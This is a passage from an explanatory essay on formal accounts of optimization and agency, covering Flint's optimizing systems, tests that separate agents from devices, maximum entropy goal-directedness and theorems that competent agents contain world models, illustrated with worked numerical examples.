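A falling stone is a weak optimizing system in Flint's sense, because it still reaches the ground if pushed sideways, but a table can stop it. If we rank outcomes by how low the stone ends up and treat 1,024 heights as equally likely, landing on the ground counts as 10 bits of optimization, but it counts as zero if the baseline already includes gravity. Yudkowsky would also say that "it falls" is a simpler description of the stone than one that gives it a goal.

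A thermostat and its room together fit Flint's definition much better. The room returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and turning the dial gives the system a new target. If the room's temperature would otherwise be equally likely to be anywhere from 5°C to 25°C each day, keeping it within a one-degree band counts as 4.3 bits of optimization a day, or nearly 1,600 bits a year. The total grows as long as the thermostat runs, so a large number of bits doesn't imply much intelligence.

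A chess program can reach a win from a vast range of board positions, but its basin of attraction excludes situations in which someone has unplugged the computer. The measured amount of optimization depends heavily on the baseline. A win counts as about 40 bits if the baseline is a random player who would beat the same opponent once in a trillion games, but as only 2 bits if the baseline is a program of equal strength that wins a quarter of its games.

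Whether the language model is an optimizing system depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Flint says that a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system, and the same seems true of a language model that produces one word and stops. Once software feeds the results of the model's actions back to it, the model can start from many different states of a program, recover from failed attempts and end with the tests passing. It is also easier to retarget than any of the other three, because one new sentence can change its target. This makes it useful, but it also lets anyone who can insert a sentence into its input redirect it.

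### Optimizing and being optimized

Altair's research group, Dovetail, accepts that balls in valleys optimize. *Defining optimization* treats agents as a more interesting special case and says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted yet. The group starts with the broad concept partly because successful agents are optimizers, so a method for detecting optimization would be a first step towards detecting agents inside AI systems. *Order-theoretic optimization* adds that a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to hold for real systems. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair also hopes to learn whether a powerful optimizing system could have an inherently limited domain.

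*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution and an amount of optimizing power *k*, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the target's expected value, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the probability of each state by *e* to the power of *k* times its target value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

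In their example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The system has learned the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the average value to people is 0.50. With a Boltzmann optimizer, it falls to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and to less than 0.01 at *k* = 50. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a single wrong value can be enough to cause such a drop. They don't show that training is likely to produce such an error. But the result holds for every optimizer that fits the definition, whatever its internal design, so they favour limiting how hard a system optimizes as well as checking its values beforehand.

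The theorem takes the optimizer and its target as given. Finding them in a real system is harder, because neither Yudkowsky's measure nor Flint's definition separates a system that optimizes from one that something else has optimized. For example, a chess program that searches for its moves could be replaced by a table that lists the same move for every position. Such tables already exist for endings with few pieces. The program and the table win from the same positions, so they have the same number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure and the same basin under Flint's definition. But the program works out its moves during the game, while the table's moves were all worked out in advance. If the rules changed, the program could search for new moves once it was given the new rules, but someone would have to replace the table.

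Yudkowsky touches on the distinction between being optimized and optimizing when he calls a Toyota Corolla an optimized object, and when he notes that Deep Blue's programmers optimized once, in building it, while Deep Blue had to optimize every game itself. The distinction is hard to draw for trained neural networks. Training selects a tiny fraction of a network's possible settings, so any well-trained network is highly optimized, whether or not it optimizes anything itself.

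The reviewer of Flint's essay proposes that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer warns that if we leave learning out, the risks from optimization include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from AI. Dovetail distinguishes agents from other optimizers by their general-purpose search. According to *Agents are dangerous*, an agent can potentially aim for anything its world model can represent, which could include changes to its own design if the model comes to include the agent itself.

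## Three tests for telling an agent from a device

Yudkowsky's advice to infer a goal only when it shortens the description of what happens resembles an older idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett described several strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the *design stance*, we use what its parts are for. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever best satisfies its desires, given its beliefs. If we know that the courier trusts the sign and wants to arrive quickly, we can predict her route without knowing anything about her brain. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour.

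He didn't say exactly how much it has to help, or compared with what. Researchers have since proposed formal tests that answer these questions differently, and the tests give conflicting results even for a thermostat.

### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about an observed sequence of actions. Either the system is a *device*, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs, or it is an agent, which chooses actions that serve some goal. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals, so each makes its predictions by averaging over them, as Solomonoff's method averages over programs. Suppose the device average gives the observed actions a probability of M_d and the agent average gives them M_g. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

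P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move can depend only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. These combine into 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, which gives more than 100 trillion rules even without randomness. If it is an agent, it takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

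Suppose the triangle makes ten moves in a straight line towards the red balloon, each the single best move and all in the same context. The device average initially gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4. After *n* identical moves, it gives the same move again a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4). The probability of all ten is therefore 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × ... × 10/13 = 1/286. The agent average gives the red balloon a prior of 1/4. Because the rate of mistakes is unknown, it then gives the first correct move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and so on, for a product of 1/11. The total is at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, since the other balloons can only add to it. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 13/15, or about 0.87.

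A hockey puck sliding towards the balloon would get the same score. If the device average also included the rule "keep going straight", with a weight of 1/4 like each balloon, the odds would fall to about even. So the result depends on which rules and goals the observer includes.

For longer paths, Orseau and colleagues report the surprise (negative natural log probability) of the triangle's moves under each hypothesis:

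| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

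The difference of 6.9 for the magenta balloon means the agent hypothesis gives those moves about 940 times the probability that the device hypothesis does. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because few simple rules would get the triangle there. The triangle that turns at walls counts as a device given the four goals on the list, which were all balloons, though one could also describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

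Orseau and colleagues let an agent change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. If they had allowed only one goal for the whole path, the triangle that changed goals would have counted as a device, because its surprise as an agent would have been 92.1. Each change makes the path less probable, so a system can change goals occasionally and still count as an agent, but one that did so at every step would be easier to describe as a device.

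Neither description fits the random path. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would give a surprise of 138.6, which is lower than under either hypothesis. The test still gives a 92% chance that the triangle is a device, because it allows only for an agent or a device.

A deeper problem appears if the list of devices includes every possible program. One of those programs is a planner that pursues a goal, so however long we observe the system, the agent hypothesis can beat the device hypothesis by at most a fixed factor, which depends on the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes programs for their running time, which again puts a large penalty on describing an agent as a device. The probability that a system is an agent then depends partly on how difficult computation is for the observer. They accept this and call the probability subjective.

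### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, so a test based on behaviour alone might count it as an agent. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

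In the example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The example has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism*, the rule that produces it from its causes. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy, the one behind the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one behind getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. An experimenter changes these mechanisms and lets the mouse learn about each change, for example over many trials. The procedure has four steps:

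1. Vary one thing at a time, hold everything else fixed and draw an arrow to whatever responds. The mouse's policy changes if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose, so both mechanisms get an arrow to the policy.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, stop the first variable from affecting anything further on and see whether the response continues. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects to block, so the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.
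3. Stop the responding variable from affecting anything and see whether the response disappears. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the cheese either.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the one at its end a decision. Here the utility is getting the cheese and the decision is which way to go. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

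Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities if the experimenter can make any change it requires and the agents always choose optimally, break ties in a fixed way and can learn about every change. No real AI system meets all these conditions. The procedure also makes mistakes when different agents share a goal. For example, it treats a robot and the human it is helping as a single agent if both have the same utility.

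The procedure can still reveal mistakes in a safety argument. A system that recommends content may get more clicks by pushing users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such models to past clicks. If users began to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the system may still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

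Their verdict on thermostats depends on whether the designers count as part of the system. Suppose somebody changes a heater to cool the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts.

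Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. The result is less helpful for assessing a finished product, because a policy that can't adapt may still pursue a harmful goal very competently in the environment it was trained for. Failing this test therefore doesn't make a system safe.

Adaptation is also a matter of degree. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. For example, a person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

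### How much a goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) answer Dennett's question about prediction with a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They start with a utility function that the system might be maximizing. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. This policy describes an agent with that goal and level of skill while assuming as little else as possible. For a single decision, it gives each action a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the action's expected utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more reliably.

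MEG uses the value of β that best predicts what the system does, and compares the result with random guessing:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it observes, and *n* is the number of actions available. π is the system's actual policy, and π_β is the policy predicted from the goal.

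Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Setting β = ln 2 predicts the 80% rate exactly, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log score of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and so would one that always avoided it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

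The measure has several desirable properties. Doubling every utility leaves it unchanged, unlike the number of bits saved in Wentworth's scheme. It is zero if the system acts completely at random or can't affect the utility. It reaches its maximum, log *n* for each decision, if the system follows a policy that is uniquely optimal.

When the goal is unknown, one can search through all the utility functions of some chosen variables and take the highest score. These variables must exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it is the only optimal policy for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

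They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Testers can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the system to reach it.

MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments in a small grid called CliffWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. Measured against the true reward, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when there was one goal square. With three goal squares the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. With four it rose slightly to 18.9. When they instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to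 the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its moves better. With one goal square, the search reached only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, because it isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

In the other experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but sometimes made a random move. When one move in ten was random, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, which seems very low for an agent that was still trying to reach the goal nine times out of ten. This is probably because the policies MEG uses for its predictions rarely make serious mistakes, whereas this agent was as likely to move randomly at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. A low score may therefore mean that the system makes a different kind of mistake from those MEG predicts.

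MEG also depends on the situations in which one observes a system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but they also criticise that earlier procedure for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that has them.

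### Which goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. MEG gives every policy in this grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the maximum, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This is correct, but it isn't much of a problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, because a grid with no cheese doesn't provide any.

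An agent's exact goal is harder to identify. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities. If the mouse ignores a piece of bread in the same place, it wasn't after just any food. But some distinctions will always be untested, and an AI system may first face a situation where one of them matters after its developers release it.

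Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical difficulty for any measure that requires the optimal policy. But it doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Kenton and colleagues' diagrams do allow policies to depend on one another.

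Looking inside the system might avoid these problems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in an answer, and others from only one or ten. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell these groups apart, even when the models had trained on different problems from those used for the classifier. Xu and Rivera treat learning from few tokens as an analogue of pursuing a goal that rewards only a few states. The analogy is loose, so the classifier may have detected how the models trained rather than whether they pursue goals.

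Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but results from one kind of simple network are limited evidence for such a broad claim. They would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, although they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions.

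### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking any of them:

- *A boundary*. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning system could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
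- *Being the source of its own actions*. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't move itself. According to Kenton and colleagues' procedure, whether a system passes this test depends on which variables the researcher includes.
- *A goal*. One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to dismiss this as meaningless.
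- *Adaptation*. A fixed rule that gives different actions for different inputs adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change to the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a *reference frame* and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later.

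Kenton and colleagues had already conceded much of this. If a researcher leaves the real utility out of the diagram, the Kenton procedure labels the variables that directly cause it as utilities. If the real decision is missing, the procedure labels the variables it directly affects as decisions.

Agency does seem to depend on a frame, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. A train's speed also depends on a frame, yet everyone who measures it relative to the ground gets the same answer. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that frames could be chosen by how well they predict or explain, which would make some better than others. Safety researchers have another reason to prefer certain frames, because they know which outcomes worry them. They can ask whether a system would change its policy if its actions no longer affected whether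 people could switch it off. That question has a definite answer once they have specified the system and the possible changes.

A company could abuse this choice by drawing the boundary or choosing the variables so that its product didn't count as an agent. Wentworth wanted definitions to withstand this kind of pressure, so regulators who relied on one of these tests would have to set the boundary and variables themselves.

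### As-if agency

A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not people find it useful. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons. Weeds aren't, because whether a plant is a weed depends on whether people want it where it's growing. If agency isn't a natural kind either, no test can show which systems are really agents.

Two theorems support this view. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that every system behaves optimally for some combination of beliefs and a goal, where the goal is to make a certain kind of success happen at least once. This is because one can always attribute a goal that no action affects, which makes every policy optimal.

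A stricter condition is that the beliefs and goal must make the system's behaviour the *only* optimal behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that all deterministic systems and no others satisfy it. A system that sometimes acts at random is in effect a mixture of deterministic policies, and at least one of those does as well as the mixture, so the random policy can't be the only best one. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment that adds a small chance of success every time the system does what it would do anyway, which makes any other policy worse. A falling stone therefore meets the condition, but a chess program that chooses at random between equally good moves doesn't. This means that requiring uniqueness is no better than requiring optimality at picking out the systems people would call agents.

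McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether one can separate agents from other systems as Orseau and colleagues try to, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop talking about agents. They study *as-if agency*, or what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and take no position on whether a true agent needs something more. A theory can explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent even if sceptics are right that the thermostat lacks some essential property.

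An as-if interpretation also has to remain valid as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system is optimal for some beliefs and goal now, it will still be optimal for an updated version of them after its next observation. The update follows Bayes's rule, except that the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. It needs to succeed only once, so if it already has, its later actions make no difference and it loses nothing by planning as if it hasn't.

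*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) applies a stricter version to a system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) The method assigns a belief to every internal state. When the system receives an observation, the belief assigned to its new state must be the one Bayes's rule would produce from the old belief, and the system's action must be optimal given that belief.

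A delivery robot could face the courier's choice. If its state before it sees the sign means "the bridge is 55% likely to be open", its state after it sees a green sign has to mean "90% likely". An interpretation in which the second state means "70% likely" fails. The beliefs don't have to be true, only consistent with one another and with a model of the world that may be wrong. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of this kind. Their definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes systems that only approximate it, probably including every large AI system.

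In reply to Rajcic and Søgaard, a proponent of the as-if approach can accept that beliefs and goals are part of an interpretation without accepting that every interpretation is equally informative. If an observer infers a goal from everything a system does, that goal predicts nothing the observer didn't already know. An interpretation gains some support when it correctly predicts what the system will do in a new situation, and Kenton and colleagues' interventions are a good way to create such situations.

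### Where the tests disagree

All three tests exclude the falling stone. Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The stone doesn't adapt to anything, and it has only one available action, so its MEG is log 1, or zero.

The three tests give different results for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers. On MEG, a working thermostat with two possible actions scores 0.69 per decision, the maximum. But a heater that is stuck on also scores 0.69 if one searches over all utility functions of temperature, because always heating is the only optimal policy for making the room as hot as possible.

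A chess program that always plays the best move is easy to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues make this point about the policy network in DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. By the same reasoning, a table that lists the best move for every position would count as an agent too. MEG also gives the same score to the table and to a program that searches, if they play the same moves.

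Kenton and colleagues' test can separate them if the rules count as information the program receives, because only the searching program adapts when someone supplies new rules. But one could also count the rules as part of the program, in which case supplying new rules amounts to building a new program and the old one hasn't adapted.

The language model raises the same question about its instructions. Under Orseau and colleagues' test, we could say that it changes goals with every new task, or that its single goal is to do what it is told. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the variables its utility can depend on, since otherwise the model may look much less goal-directed than it is. If someone tells a capable model that the command it uses to run tests now deletes files, it will usually stop using that command. It can adapt in this way even though its weights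 stay fixed while people use it, which might seem to make it fail Kenton and colleagues' test like other trained policies. Researchers have begun to measure such behaviour in language-model agents, and if a system adapts well enough to enough changes of this kind, it is possible to recover a world model from its behaviour.

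## World models that competent agents must contain

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. Their result is now called the good regulator theorem. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A regulator is successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

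To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcome more predictable, so this regulator isn't as successful as it could be. A successful regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that have the same outcome, and it becomes simpler if it always picks one of them. Its actions are then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model of the system.

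A constant function meets this definition. A shutter that never opens keeps a darkroom dark in any weather, and its response, "stay closed", is trivially a function of the weather. The shutter therefore counts as a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The definition of success is also odd, because a heater that reliably keeps a bedroom at 45°C is as successful as one that keeps it at 20°C.

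Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "model" has so many definitions that one might seem able to make "practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" and then pick a definition that fits. They still thought their own definition was worth stating. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that use no internal model.

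*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves an as-if version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly. But other interpretations may be simpler, and the environment these attributed beliefs describe need not be the real one. To learn about the real environment from an agent's competence, we have to require more than success at one task.

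### Reading a causal model from a doctor's choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions when somebody intervenes in its environment, its policy determines a causal model. This model specifies which variables cause which and how probable each variable's values are given its causes. Correlations alone aren't enough for this robustness. Smoke and fire usually occur together, but an agent that calls the fire brigade whenever it sees smoke will call needlessly when somebody switches on a smoke machine.

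Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden cause determines which one works. Suppose an old drug cures 60% of patients. A new drug works only against one strain of the disease, and the doctor can't see which strain a patient has. In a simulation, an experimenter gives each patient that strain with probability α, tells the doctor what α is, and watches what she prescribes. She prescribes the old drug when α is low and switches to the new one when α is high enough. If she switches at α = 0.75, she is acting as if the new drug cures 80% of patients with that strain, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the old drug's cure rate.

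A doctor who is only nearly optimal gives a less precise answer. If the new drug actually cures 80% of patients with that strain and her regret can be as high as 3 cures per 100 patients, she might switch anywhere between α = 0.71 and α = 0.79. The experimenter would then estimate a cure rate between 76% and 84%.

Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables. Their interventions can fix a variable's value, shift it, flip it or hide it from the agent. The experimenter mixes two interventions in different proportions, finds the proportion at which the agent changes its decision, and uses it to solve for an unknown probability. If the agent responds optimally to every such mixture, its decisions determine the whole causal diagram and all the probabilities in it, including those of variables the agent never observes.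 If the agent's regret is at most δ, the experimenter may miss some weak causal links, and when δ is small, the errors in these probabilities grow in proportion to it.

The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the environment. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables that determine its utility. In the example, prescribing the new drug doesn't change whether the patient would respond to it. Diagnosis and prediction fit this assumption, but most robotics tasks don't. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the assumption.

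The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, a harder condition to meet and one that no human doctor could satisfy. The condition is easier to meet because the agent is told which intervention is in force. The theorem also applies to agents that cope with unannounced interventions, since they could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

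Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the same variables. A medical system robust enough to meet the theorem's conditions would therefore contain the information needed to harm patients as well as cure them.

### Goals in sequence

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps and change their environment as they go. They vary the agent's goals instead of intervening in its environment. Their result bears on an old argument about whether competent machines need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to it.

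The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). These transition probabilities are the world model to be recovered. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting simple ones in sequence or allowing alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

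An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose we want to know how likely it is that a robot's push will open a door that sometimes sticks. We have the robot press a blue or red button and then push the door 10 times, going back to it after each push. The robot achieves its goal if it pressed blue and at most *r* pushes open the door, or if it pressed red and more than *r* do. It can't make the door stick less, so its choice of button shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

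If each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, the chance of at most 2 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. A perfect robot presses red when *r* is 2 and blue when *r* is 3. We can infer from this switch that the median number of successes is 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. The estimate is rough because the robot would switch at the same point if the probability were 0.26 or 0.35, but more pushes would narrow the range.

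For a deterministic agent with a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds 2 to the depth, 1 for reaching and pushing the door and 1 for the result. The button adds 1, so a goal of depth 101 contains 50 pushes. If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5/80), or about 0.08. If the failure rate is instead 0.9 and the depth is 1,001, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07.

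Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the robot reveals a lot, because it has to press one button or the other and may press the wrong one only if that bet is at least a tenth as likely to succeed as the right one. With 500 pushes at even odds, this is true only when *r* is within about 15 of 250. For any other *r* the robot has to bet correctly, so the error can't be much more than 0.03. The general bound is looser because it has to hold for every probability and every depth.

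The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If a push breaks the door one time in a thousand, the error bound for depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.2 is 0.005, five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while treating the break as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly notes that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that determine whether they succeed at their tasks. This is a serious gap for safety, because people may want to know what an agent expects in the rare situations that its tasks seldom test.

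### Why immediate goals reveal so little

Suppose a robot wants a door open at the next step, and either of two levers might open it. The robot has to know which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It makes the same choice whether the levers work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy puts no useful bound on any transition probability. Goals that involve a sequence of attempts reveal more, because the agent has to judge whether something will happen more than a certain number of times, and the experimenter can vary that number.

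Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents, and then extracted a model from each agent's choices. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell in proportion to 1/√*n* as the depth *n* of the goals the agents could handle increased. This suggests that the method can work even when its assumptions fail, at least in small artificial worlds.

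Letcher and Fellows (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract world models from the values an agent learns instead of from its choices. Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate a *Q-value* for each state and action, which is the total future reward they expect after taking that action in that state. The Bellman equation says that a Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, usually with a discount for delay. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads either to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0. If its Q-value is 7 and there is no discount, the better state must have a probability of 70%. More possible next states add more unknowns, but each additional reward function supplies another equation.

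Letcher and Fellows prove that Q-values for a sufficiently rich set of reward functions determine a unique and accurate world model. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to chosen positions, extracted its world model, and trained new policies entirely inside that model. The new policies were nearly optimal for goals involving the arm's velocity, though the original agent had trained only on positions. An agent can therefore contain enough information to train policies for goals it was never trained on.

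Pursuing new goals requires less knowledge than coping with interventions. If smoke and fire are both part of the current state, an agent can learn how each action changes the state without knowing whether fire causes smoke or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that their theorem doesn't recover this causal direction, but the 2024 theorem does.

Richens and colleagues also contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs from an agent's preferences, because those beliefs can be false. Their result assumes that the agent is competent instead of consistent, and competence depends on what the world is really like. If we assume only that an agent does well by the standards of its own beliefs, the same bets recover those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

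### Randomness and hidden states

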